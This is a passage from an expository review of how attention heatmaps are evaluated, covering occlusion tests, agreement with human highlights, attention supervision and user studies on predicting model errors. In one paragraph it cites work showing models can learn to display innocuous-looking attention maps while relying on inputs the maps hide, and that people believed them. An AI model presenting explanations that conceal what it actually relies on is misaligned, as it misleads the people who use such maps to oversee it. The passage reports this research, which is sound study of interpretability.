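As in the tests on text, a correct heatmap can fail an occlusion test when the evidence is repeated, because no single region is necessary. Suppose an X-ray shows the same disease in both lungs and either would be enough for a "yes". The causal map is then blank in both places, so a heatmap that correctly coloured both lungs would fail. Sadanandan and Behzadan hid one patch at a time, so redundancy may have pushed their correlations towards zero, though it does not obviously explain why some were negative.

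The size of the hidden area causes a related problem. An enlarged heart covers many patches of a 16 × 16 grid, so the model can still recognise it when one patch is hidden. A tiny nodule fills only part of a patch, so hiding that patch also hides the tissue around it. Xiong and colleagues developed a method that hides whole anatomical regions, such as the outline of the heart or one lung. On ImaGenome, its maps overlapped with the annotated evidence by 54.3%, compared with 22.2% for ordinary occlusion. Some of this gain probably comes from using regions that resemble the annotations, but it also shows how much a causal map depends on what its maker hides.

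Grey squares are also rare in training images. If covering a region with one changes the answer, the cause may be the missing evidence or the square itself. On an X-ray, a grey patch over a dark lung might resemble disease. For CheXagent, replacing the grey fill with blur raised the effect of hiding the radiologist's box from 0.568 to 0.692, so the grey colour changed the size of the effect but did not create it. In the AnswerMap experiments, grey and blur gave nearly identical results. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried other fills, and none made their PadChest correlations positive.

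Comparing each result with the result of covering a random region removes some of the effect of unnatural inputs, because both images contain an artificial patch. Realistic editing removes more of this effect, but it adds a second model whose mistakes can affect the result. It also isn't always better, since Xiong and colleagues got a stronger signal for their own method from blacked-out boxes than from realistic edits.

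Hiding pixels also differs from blocking attention. Layers mix information between image tokens as they do between words, so a token in the background may contain information about the heart. Hiding the background pixels would then do little, while preventing the model from attending to that token could change the answer. A heatmap could therefore fail an occlusion test even though it accurately showed which tokens the model used. But people take a heatmap's colours to refer to the picture underneath, so the occlusion test is the relevant one for them.

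## Comparing attention heatmaps with what people mark as important

Unlike occlusion tests, plausibility tests need human judges. Researchers either ask people to mark the words or regions that matter and measure how well a heatmap matches the marks, or show people two heatmaps and ask which they prefer.

### Scoring a match

Suppose a reader marks "dull" and "wasted" as the words that make a film review negative, and an attention layer gives the words these invented weights:

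| | A | dull | film | with | a | wasted | cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Marked by the reader | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

One method compares the words with the highest attention weights to the words the reader marked. The top two words are "dull" and "film". Half of these are words the reader marked (a precision of 0.5), and they include half of the reader's words (a recall of 0.5), so the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is also 0.5. Counting the top three words adds "wasted" and raises the F1 score to 0.8. The score therefore depends on how many words the researcher counts.

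The area under the curve (AUC) avoids that choice. If every marked word is paired with every unmarked word, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the marked word has the higher weight. Here that is true of all 2 × 5 = 10 pairs except "wasted" and "film", so the AUC is 0.9. Chance would give 0.5. Long texts contain many words that nobody would mark, which makes a high AUC fairly easy to reach. Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which drops more sharply when unmarked words are near the top of the ranking.

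When human maps are graded, such as records of where people looked, researchers usually compute their correlation with the attention heatmaps. A score on any measure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other and how well a map that ignores the model would score.

### Uncovering a blurred photograph

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) collected human maps by showing people a blurred photograph with a question about it and having them rub parts of the picture with the mouse to sharpen them. In the version that Das and colleagues chose, participants also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. A second group answered from the partly sharpened pictures and got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% for the original photographs, so the maps covered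 nearly everything a person needs. About 800 workers produced maps for almost 60,000 question-image pairs.

Das and colleagues compared these maps with the attention weights of two VQA networks. They shrank every map to a 14 × 14 grid and calculated rank correlations. The last column gives the correlations after excluding human maps that resembled a simple bright spot in the centre.

| Map compared with the human maps | All images | Without centred human maps |
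|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention network, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Prediction of where people look without a question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |

The networks' attention matched the human maps much less closely than another person's map did. It also did worse than a program that predicts where people look in a photograph when they have no question to answer. That program did well mainly because it tends to highlight the centre, where photographers tend to put the main subject. A map that was simply bright in the middle had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps.

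Once Das and colleagues removed the centred human maps, the networks had the higher correlations, which suggests that their attention did respond to the question. But the correlations were then close to zero. The second comparison also penalises any network that has learned a sensible preference for the centre, because it keeps only the questions for which looking at the centre is a mistake.

### Highlighting words in reviews

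Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, asked people to judge whether Yelp restaurant reviews were positive or negative and highlight the words that indicated this. Three people marked each of 5,000 reviews. Sen and colleagues used AUC to compare the marks with the attention weights of two recurrent networks, one that read the text only from beginning to end and one that read it in both directions.

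| Length of review | Two people | Person and two-way network | Words all three people marked and two-way network | Person and one-way network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.73–0.75 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.79 | 0.57–0.59 |
| 100 words | 0.71–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.59 |
| 200 words | 0.69–0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On short reviews, the two-way network agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. This comparison slightly overstates the network's agreement, because its weights rank every word, and AUC tends to be higher for a full ranking than for a person's all-or-nothing marks. Agreement fell as the reviews got longer, especially for the network.

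The one-way network classified 91% of the short reviews correctly, against 93% for the two-way network, although its attention matched what people marked far less closely. In negative reviews, the words it weighted most included 2.28 positive words for every negative one, while the words people marked included only 0.20. A network can therefore classify well even when its heatmap makes little sense to a reader. One likely reason is that information from a word like "terrible" also reaches later positions, so the network can attend to one of those instead of the word itself.

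People also disagreed with one another, so there is often no single human map to compare a heatmap with. In 50-word reviews, each of three annotators marked 10 to 12 words on average, but all three agreed on only five, and together they marked 22 different words. Some people highlighted single words and others whole sentences. One reviewer wrote "go for it" to anyone who wanted a quick meal and "otherwise look elsewhere". One annotator called the review positive and marked the first phrase, while another called it negative and marked the second.

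Sen and colleagues conclude that attention in bidirectional networks can serve as a human-like explanation. They accept that attention is not faithful, so their claim is only about plausibility.

### Comparing two sentences

Attention did worse on natural language inference. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025, first presented in 2021), Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot used the e-SNLI dataset, in which people had highlighted about 18% of the words to explain the right answer. Their model encoded each sentence with a bidirectional recurrent network, then used a summary of one sentence to attend to the words of the other. They examined only pairs in which the second sentence followed logically from the first.

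The attention weights fell mostly on articles, punctuation and other tokens that explain little to a reader. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues built a map without using the trained model. It ignored common function words and scored each remaining word by how close its meaning was to the words of the other sentence. This map matched the human highlights well. When they used the map as the standard instead, at a middle threshold, the human highlights had an AUC of 0.63 and the model's attention 0.52, hardly better than chance.

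Some of the mismatch with the human highlights may come from the annotators' instructions, which were to focus on the less obvious words and not on words that appear in both sentences. If a model correctly relied on the word "bar" appearing in both, its heatmap would score lower for showing that.

### Asking people which map they prefer

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people to compare explanations directly. They trained two convolutional networks on 1,800 film reviews, and both networks gave each sentence a weight. One learned the weights only from classifying the reviews, as ordinary attention does. The other also learned from human rationales, which are sentences that people had marked as reasons for the label. It classified 90.0% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 88.5% for ordinary attention.

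Strout and colleagues used the 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, two copies of a review along with its label. Each copy had three sentences highlighted, and the workers chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the label.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
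|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human rationales, against ordinary attention | 43.5% | 20.5% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary attention, against random sentences | 57.2% | 15.7% | 27.1% |

Ordinary attention was thus fairly plausible, and training on rationales made it more so. In Strout and colleagues' examples, the network trained on rationales highlighted more sentences of opinion and fewer about the plot than the network with ordinary attention. The workers knew nothing about how either network reached its label, so their preferences measure only plausibility.

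Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both networks misclassified. The network trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the network with ordinary attention highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. They had too few cases to draw a firm conclusion, but if the pattern holds, the more convincing explanations would make errors harder to notice.

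### Training attention to look human

The usual way to make attention more plausible is to add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

The first term measures errors on the task, the second measures how far the attention is from what the researcher wants, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared three versions of the second term in recurrent networks:

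- Regularisation penalises attention that is spread over many words, and needs no human marks.
- Supervision penalises differences from the words that people highlighted.
- Semi-supervision replaces the human marks with a map from a simple rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives.

They tested the methods on e-SNLI, on the Yelp reviews of Sen and colleagues, and on HateXplain, a set of social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. Regularisation and supervision improved AUPRC on all three datasets. Semi-supervision helped on e-SNLI and Yelp but had little effect on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another.

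Too much regularisation on e-SNLI, with *λ* at 0.06, shrank the attention for one pair of sentences to "with" in the first and "rug" in the second, and lowered the F1 score on the task from 0.815 to about 0.793. Supervision also reduced accuracy on e-SNLI, which the paper attributes to the unusual instructions given to annotators.

On Yelp, semi-supervision produced more plausible maps than supervision did. The trained attention was about as plausible as the rule's own map, which had an AUPRC of 0.65. The rule makes its map without the network, using word types and how often annotators had marked each word. Since such a map can score this well, a high plausibility score can't show that a map describes the network.

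For every method, plausibility fell as the networks grew from one recurrent layer to three and then five. This fits the earlier evidence that layers mix information between positions. After preliminary experiments with models like BERT, Nguyen and colleagues saw little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible attention.

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) got more plausible maps from BERT without changing it, by training a small separate network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark. For each word, ExpNet takes the attention weights in both directions between that word and the marker that BERT uses for classification. It takes these from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, which gives 24 weights per word, and outputs an attribution map. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 scores against human marks.

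| Map | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Raw attention was only slightly more plausible than randomly chosen words on two tasks, and less plausible on the third. ExpNet was the most plausible on all three, although a language model, not people, had marked the important words in most of its training examples for film reviews and grammar.

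Mihaila defends plausibility as the better standard for high-stakes uses, partly because deleting words to test faithfulness produces unnatural text. Deletion tests do have this weakness, but plausibility is not a substitute for them. Training ExpNet did not change BERT's predictions or the reasons for them, and ExpNet learned only from texts that BERT had classified correctly. Even if BERT were relying on a critic's signature, ExpNet might still highlight the words a person would choose.

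### When plausible maps are less faithful

Researchers can directly test whether plausible maps are faithful by using human maps as explanations of a model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, recorded people's eye movements and compared the resulting maps with attribution maps from Grad-CAM and related methods. They did not test attention weights. They defined plausibility as similarity to the human maps, which made the human maps perfectly plausible. They measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests.

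For two networks that classified photographs, the human maps were less faithful than the Grad-CAM maps. People and networks apparently used different parts of the image. Maps from people who explained the label were more faithful than maps from people who only named the object, perhaps because people need less of the picture to recognise a lion than to explain how to recognise one.

By contrast, for two networks that located vehicles in driving scenes, the human maps were usually more faithful than the computed ones, even though the participants knew nothing about the networks. A car occupies a definite area that both a person and a network need to find, so it makes sense that their maps would agree.

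Liu and colleagues then adjusted how they computed the attribution maps, using eight learned settings, to make the maps resemble the human ones. For the photograph classifiers, this raised plausibility but slightly lowered faithfulness in most cases. For Yolo-v5s, one of the vehicle detectors, it raised both. The correlation with human maps rose from 0.36 to 0.69, and the deletion score, where higher means more faithful, from 0.45 to 0.57.

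Most of that improvement came from smoothing. Smoothing alone gave a correlation of 0.67 and a deletion score of 0.56. The human maps had helped to correct spotty heatmaps of a detector that stayed the same, which is useful but does not mean that human-like maps are faithful in general. Across individual images, the correlation between plausibility and faithfulness never exceeded 0.18.

### When training changes the model as well

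Unlike redrawing a map, supervising the attention weights during training affects the model's computation. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured how this supervision affects plausibility and faithfulness. Their recurrent networks classified the relation between two things in a sentence. For example, "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare" describes the first as bad for the second, and the human rationale is "hurt".

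They added a penalty for the distance between the network's attention and a target that divided the weight equally among the words of the rationale. To measure faithfulness, they masked each word in turn and found the one whose loss reduced the network's confidence most. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, starting with the highest attention weight, to reach that word. A faithful map should need only one or two checks. On GFBF, a dataset about whether one thing is good or bad for another, the averages were:

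| Word to find | Ordinary attention | Trained with 100 rationales | Trained with all rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word marked by a person | 8.00 | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| Word that influenced the network most | 8.46 | 2.06 | 2.02 |

The second row covers correct predictions, and the figures for wrong ones were similar. Training made the attention more plausible and much more faithful. It also raised the network's accuracy at classifying relations from 80.4% to 88.7%.

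On MPQA, a dataset of opinions that one party holds about another, training improved plausibility. People preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0%. When words were checked in order of trained attention, starting with the highest, it took an average of 17 checks to find the most influential word. The words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with about 50% for a random order. Zhong and colleagues do not give these figures for ordinary attention on MPQA, so it is unclear whether training made faithfulness better or worse.

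They suspect that the rationales caused the problem. Those in GFBF averaged fewer than two words, while those in MPQA averaged more than four and included words such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Forcing attention onto a redundant word makes the map less faithful if the network does not use that word. But this can hardly be the whole explanation. If the most influential word had usually been in the rationale, and attention had followed the rationale, about five checks would have been enough. The network was probably often relying on something else, even though its accuracy on MPQA had risen from 62.4% to 68.7%.

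### Whether to supervise attention

The best argument for supervising attention with human rationales is that it can teach a model to use better evidence. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the last-layer attention of four transformers towards human rationales. BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments rose by 14% on topics it had not seen in training, compared with 1% on familiar topics. One would expect this difference if the rationales had made BERT rely less on topic-specific vocabulary.

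The benefit was unreliable, however. None of the other three models improved on new topics, and supervision raised each model's average score on 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks. Kamp and colleagues point out that a model may gain nothing because it already used the marked words, or may get worse because it has lost a shortcut that worked on the test data. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to whether supervision worked. The newspaper's classifier, for instance, would probably score lower on J.M.'s past reviews if it stopped using the signature, even though it would be a better classifier.

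The argument against supervision is that it may make the heatmap look better without making it more faithful. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that models can learn to produce acceptable attention maps while relying on inputs that the maps show as ignored, and that people believed these maps. Attention can also mislead unintentionally, as in the MPQA network, where it looked more convincing than was justified.

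Human marks also stop being an independent check once a model has trained on them. If the newspaper trained its classifier to attend to "dull" and "wasted", a heatmap with those words in red would show that this training had affected the attention weights. To find out whether the classifier still used J.M.'s signature, the developer would have to remove the signature or test the classifier on reviews J.M. wrote about films he liked.

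## Whether heatmaps help people predict a model's answers and errors

The newspaper's developer might still hope to learn when the classifier tends to fail by studying many heatmaps. Researchers can test this directly by asking people to predict a model's errors (failure prediction) or its answers (simulation). If people learn something about a model from its heatmaps, they should predict better than people who never saw them. Few researchers have run these tests with real attention weights, and most who did used VQA models built between 2016 and 2021.

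### Feedback helped and maps did not

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a VQA network that computes attention over both the image and the words of the question. They picked seven common questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "What room is this?", and gave each worker on Mechanical Turk one question with 100 images, the first 50 for practice and the last 50 for the test. The 280 workers gave 28,000 responses. During practice, some workers learned after each guess whether the network had been right or, in the simulation task, what it had answered.

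| Guesses | Failure prediction | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time ("correct" or "no") | 58.29% | 13.40% |
| Network's usual answer to each question | – | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Fifty examples with feedback raised people's scores for predicting the network's failures by 13.09 percentage points and more than doubled their scores for predicting its answers. People had learned patterns in those answers. The network usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than clock times.

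Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that explanations made no statistically significant difference to either task. Some workers saw the network's attention heatmap, some saw a Grad-CAM attribution map, and some saw a bar chart of the network's confidence in its five best answers, without the answers themselves. The result was the same in all three arrangements tested: explanations throughout, combined with feedback; explanations and feedback during practice only; and explanations during the test for people who had received no feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

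The study could have missed a small benefit. In its 2017 version, *It Takes Two to Tango*, each arrangement had 14 people, who made 700 test guesses in total. With groups this small, chance alone can move the difference between two groups by about 4.5 points in either direction, and variation between people widens that margin. The experiment therefore rules out a benefit as large as that of feedback, but not one of two or three points.

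The attribution maps did contain some information about failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small network to predict the VQA model's failures from the question and ordinary image features, and it was right 65% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps in place of the image features, accuracy was 73.14%. That network learned from tens of thousands of examples, while people had 50. Another network, given the probabilities of all 1,000 possible answers, reached 81%. *It Takes Two to Tango* suggests showing people this network's score, which might well help them more than a map.

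In the failure prediction task, people never saw the network's answer, because they could simply have checked it against the photograph. The task therefore measures how well people understand how the model tends to behave. Its results have limited bearing on everyday use, where someone who sees the answer beside the heatmap has a different and often easier job, unless the answer is hard to check.

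### Attention on the right region

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), Ray, Cogswell and colleagues repeated the failure prediction test with a transformer. Their heatmaps showed the average attention over all heads in the last layer. People who saw only the image and the question correctly predicted whether the model would succeed or fail 57.18% of the time, compared with 56.87% for people who also saw the heatmap.

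To explain this result, the researchers measured the relevance of each heatmap by its rank correlation with a human map from the collection of Das and colleagues. People guessed that the model was correct more often when relevance was high. That is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who looks at the wrong part of a picture will probably give the wrong answer. But the model's average relevance was nearly the same when it answered correctly (0.32) as when it did not (0.31). In one example, the model is asked what kind of truck a photograph shows. Its attention covers the truck, but it answers "pickup" when the truck is a dump truck.

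An invented example shows how little such a clue helps. Suppose the heatmap covers the relevant region for 60 of 100 right answers and 59 of 100 wrong ones. Someone who guesses "correct" when the region is covered and "wrong" when it isn't will correctly judge 60 of the right answers and 41 of the wrong ones, or 50.5% overall.

The evidence that people reasoned this way is only a correlation. A clear photograph of one large object might produce a relevant heatmap and also lead people to expect a correct answer, even without a map. Ray and colleagues do not report whether relevance also correlated with the guesses of the group that saw no maps, which would have helped check this. Their account still fits the earlier finding that people in studies of image heatmaps tend to infer from the map that the AI is correct. Heatmaps from newer models are no better a clue to correctness, since Mann and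 colleagues found attention tightly focused on the right object in about 15% of the LLaVA-1.5 failures they examined.

If people read relevance as correctness, making heatmaps look more human could make them less informative about errors. Ray and colleagues trained an extra module to produce maps that resembled the human ones. These maps had a relevance of 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, so they looked convincing in both cases.

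### Adding a map of likely errors

Ray and colleagues proposed showing a second map, which they call an error map, beside the first. The same module learned to predict whether the VQA model would fail, and they applied Grad-CAM to that prediction to colour the regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. When the error map highlights the truck, the reader should suspect that the model has misread the truck, even though its attention is in the right place.

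They tested error maps paired with each of two other maps. One showed the attention of a single head, chosen because its relevance differed most between right and wrong answers (0.35 against 0.31). The other was the human-like map. The last column here is the average of the two before it.

| What people saw | All questions | Model right | Model wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% | 56.7% |
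| Ordinary attention heatmap | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% | 56.4% |
| Single-head heatmap and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% | 60.0% |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% | 60.1% |

With the single-head heatmap and the error map, people caught 60.42% of the model's failures, up from 49.31%. Their accuracy on the model's right answers fell from 64.02% to 59.53%, so some of the gain came from a greater readiness to guess "wrong". The average of the two rates, which accounts for this, rose by a little over three percentage points. The paper's abstract describes the improvement as 30%, which makes it seem much larger than the absolute figures do.

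It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the error maps. Nobody saw an error map alone, and both new groups also saw a different first map. The groups answered different sets of questions too. Judging by the percentages, the model was right on about 54% of questions in the first two groups, 47% in the third and 50% in the fourth. A three-point difference would be a little more than two standard errors if all the ratings were independent, but five people rated each question, so the real uncertainty is larger.

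The module behind the error maps predicted failures correctly about 70% of the time, more often than the people who looked at its maps did. Warning people that the answer was probably wrong might have helped them more than showing them maps to explain why.

### Two studies in which explanations helped

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable result in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. Ninety people, in six groups of 15, predicted whether a visual question answering (VQA) network would answer correctly. One group saw no explanations. The others saw attention heatmaps; attention over whole objects; attention heatmaps they could redraw; a mixture of boxes, diagrams and text; or all of these together. After each guess, everyone saw the right answer and the network's top five answers.

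All five groups with explanations predicted better overall than the group without. The difference was clear when the network was wrong (p < 0.0001) and not significant when it was right (p = 0.061). But the chi-squared test behind these figures appears to count each of the 10,513 trials as independent, although one person made many of them. A person who is good at the task, or gloomy about the network, affects more than a hundred trials at once. If *n* trials come from people who each contribute *m*, and two trials by the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the trials are worth only about

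$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The group with ordinary attention heatmaps completed 1,826 trials, about 122 per person. With an assumed correlation of just 0.05, those trials would be worth about 260. The real p-values must be larger than the published ones, though one can't tell by how much. The test also seems to pool all the kinds of explanation, so it does not isolate attention heatmaps.

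People rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their guess. Higher ratings went with better guesses when the network was right and worse guesses when it was wrong. One would expect this if people found an explanation helpful when it made the answer look well founded. The people who could redraw the heatmap and watch the network's answer change were more confident in their first guesses than the other groups with explanations, but less accurate on average. Ray and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, later listed this study among those in which attention maps were not very helpful.

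The strongest result in favour of heatmaps comes from Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*. Participants ranked four types of question (actions, attributes such as colour, objects and counting) by how well a model handled them. They gave a new ranking after each of 25 blocks, which contained one question of each type. Everyone saw the model's five best answers with their probabilities, and half the participants also saw an attention heatmap. The study used two models, an older network and a newer one containing a small transformer, and had ten people per group.

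| Model | Correlation with true ranking, no heatmap | With heatmap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.07 |
| Newer network | 0.611 | 0.921 | 0.000000037 |

Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of four items gives a rank correlation of 0.8. People who saw the newer network's heatmaps therefore got the order nearly right on average, while those without them typically made a couple of mistakes. For the older network, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

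The tiny p-value is hard to interpret because Alipour and colleagues do not state which observations they treated as independent in their t-test. If each person was one observation, with ten people in each group, a p-value that small would require the two groups to differ by about four standard deviations, which is hard to believe for such a coarse measure. They more probably used repeated rankings, or averages of successive blocks, from the same 20 people. The learning curves rise smoothly, so successive blocks are far from independent.

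The result also calls for caution because the two groups without heatmaps differed by 0.146, nearly half of the improvement attributed to the newer network's heatmaps. Some of this gap may come from the models, since the newer network was almost equally accurate on actions (88%) and attributes (87%), which makes their true order hard to learn from 25 examples of each. But with only ten people per group, the gap may also reflect chance differences between the participants. The result is encouraging and worth testing again with more people.

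### Knowing a model's weak subjects

Even if that result holds, ranking question types is a different skill from predicting individual errors. The newer network answered 88.35% of action questions correctly, 86.63% of attribute questions, 71.84% of object questions and 60.14% of counting questions. Someone who knew only these figures would do best to guess "correct" every time, because the network is right more often than not on every type. With equal numbers of each type, they would score 76.7% on failure prediction, the same as someone who always guesses "correct" without knowing the figures.

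The same knowledge would help slightly with the older network, which answered 45.78% of counting questions correctly. Guessing "wrong" on every counting question would raise the score from 65.6% to 67.7%. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because people could learn a good deal about a model's weak subjects from heatmaps without a visible gain in the experiments of Chandrasekaran or Ray.

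Knowing a model's weak subjects is still useful, because a person who knows that it counts badly can count the objects themselves or give the task to something else. That knowledge does not help them tell which of two counting answers is wrong, though people commonly use a heatmap printed beside a single answer to make that kind of judgment.

### Guessing from the highlighted words alone

For text, attention weights did better than gradients in an unusual form of simulation. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) showed people only the words with the highest attention weights in a text, in shuffled order, and asked them to guess the classifier's label. On film reviews, people matched the classifier 89.25% of the time with five words chosen by attention and 73.5% with five chosen by gradients. On pairs of sentences, for which people saw four words of the first sentence and all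 of the second, the figures were 72% and 65.75%.

This shows that the attention weights of these recurrent classifiers mark informative words, as the comparisons with human highlights also suggested, but not that a heatmap helps someone who can read the whole text. The classifier labelled about 92% of film reviews correctly, so a careful reader of the full review would probably agree with it about as often as the people who saw five words did. Treviso and Martins didn't test such readers. Their participants also matched the true label 88.25% of the time, almost as often as they matched the classifier, so they may have learned what the reviewer thought but little about how the classifier worked.

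In the newspaper example, people who saw only "dull" and "wasted" would guess the classifier's label correctly and learn nothing about the signature.

### Tests with attribution maps

Other researchers have run larger or more careful tests with attribution maps. Their results apply to attention heatmaps only by analogy, but people reading either kind of map have much the same task.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples with their outcomes: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw an attribution map beside each example. The maps were made by layer-wise relevance propagation,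 which distributes the output's score backwards through the network to the individual pixels. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging, so the maps could help only if participants learned something from the examples that applied to new photographs.

The heatmaps helped a little. People who saw them predicted 60.7% of outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The analysis counted each person once, which makes it sounder than a test that counts each trial separately. But everyone judged the same 14 photographs, and another set might give a different result. Showing the classifier's numerical scores made no significant difference.

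Across all participants, people predicted the classifier's answer correctly 79.4% of the time when it had correctly found the animal, 46.9% for false alarms and 36.7% for misses. They did worse than a coin toss on both kinds of error. They expected the classifier to be correct 67.3% of the time, but Alqaraawi and colleagues had chosen photographs on which it was correct only 42.9% of the time. Because of the study's design, we cannot firmly conclude whether the maps helped people predict errors in particular.

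The maps did change what people paid attention to. When asked which features the classifier used, people who saw maps named parts that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines, in 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for people who didn't. They mentioned the background and colour less often. A map cannot highlight poor lighting or low contrast, because these affect the whole image, so it may draw attention away from a common cause of failure. Maps also often show very little when the classifier misses an animal, because it detected little evidence to display.

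In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people far more opportunity to learn. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's label, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence and watched its output change as they typed. During practice, but not in the test, the screen highlighted the words that mattered to the model, according to one of several methods. The study had 173 participants, about 25 per group. The table covers the groups that worked with a BERT classifier.

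| Explanation during practice | Simulation | Labels flipped by editing, test | Confidence lowered, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same, with a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

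No explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the model's output. This is a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's, because people could test their theories on the model and saw its output for about 225 versions of the reviews on average. The result also can't be explained by people ignoring the highlights, since they made over 40% of their edits on highlighted words.

People who had seen the cue list during practice were much better at editing reviews to change BERT's label in the test. To make the list, Arora and colleagues trained a simple model to copy BERT's labels on thousands of reviews and took the 20 words that counted most towards each label. The ordinary highlights, which explain one review at a time, gave no such benefit once they were removed. As with the ranking of question types, people seem to gain more from a summary of how a model generally behaves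 than from an explanation of one decision. The large effect of feedback in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment also fits this pattern.

### Guessing what a sensible person would say

If a model is usually right, people can predict its answers by answering the questions themselves, which can hide or exaggerate the effect of a heatmap in a simulation study. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, connect this to belief bias, the tendency to judge a claim by whether it agrees with what one already believes. Classic demonstrations use arguments such as "all birds are animals, no animals can fly, so no birds can fly", which is logically valid but which people reject more often than the same argument about cats.

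To separate understanding from prior belief, González and colleagues used two BERT models that answer a question by selecting text from a passage. One was good at the task. They trained the other to follow a silly rule, which was to select the first appearance in the passage of the question's last word. Asked "Who directed Casablanca?", it would answer "Casablanca". People who saw the model's actual answer after each guess at it had a fair chance to discover the rule. Some participants also saw attribution maps, which highlighted the ten words that most influenced the model's choice according to either plain gradients or integrated gradients. The highlights stayed visible while people guessed.

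| Model | Highlights | Guess matched the model | Guess matched the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None | 45% | 46% |
| Good | Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Good | Plain gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Rule-following | None | 16% | 48% |
| Rule-following | Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Rule-following | Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |

People who saw highlights adjusted their predictions to the model's errors, while people without them kept predicting the right answer even after the model had repeatedly failed to give it. Integrated gradients worked best when the model behaved sensibly, and plain gradients worked best when it did not. A researcher who tested only the sensible model would therefore have recommended the wrong method for exposing a bad one.

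These large gains don't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, because the tests were different. Here the answer was a few words from the passage, and the highlights marked the words that most affected where the predicted answer began and ended, so participants could often read the answer off the screen. Hase and Bansal avoided this leak by removing explanations from the test. González and colleagues object that removing them makes the task too hard to learn, so people fall back on their own beliefs. Both points have merit. The gain measures what readers can extract from a heatmap while looking at it, and is only weak evidence of what they would know without it.

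The highlights helped less with the good model when González and colleagues added a distracting sentence to each passage. People matched the model's answers 38% of the time without highlights, 52% with integrated gradients and 49% with plain gradients, but the gain from plain gradients was not statistically significant.

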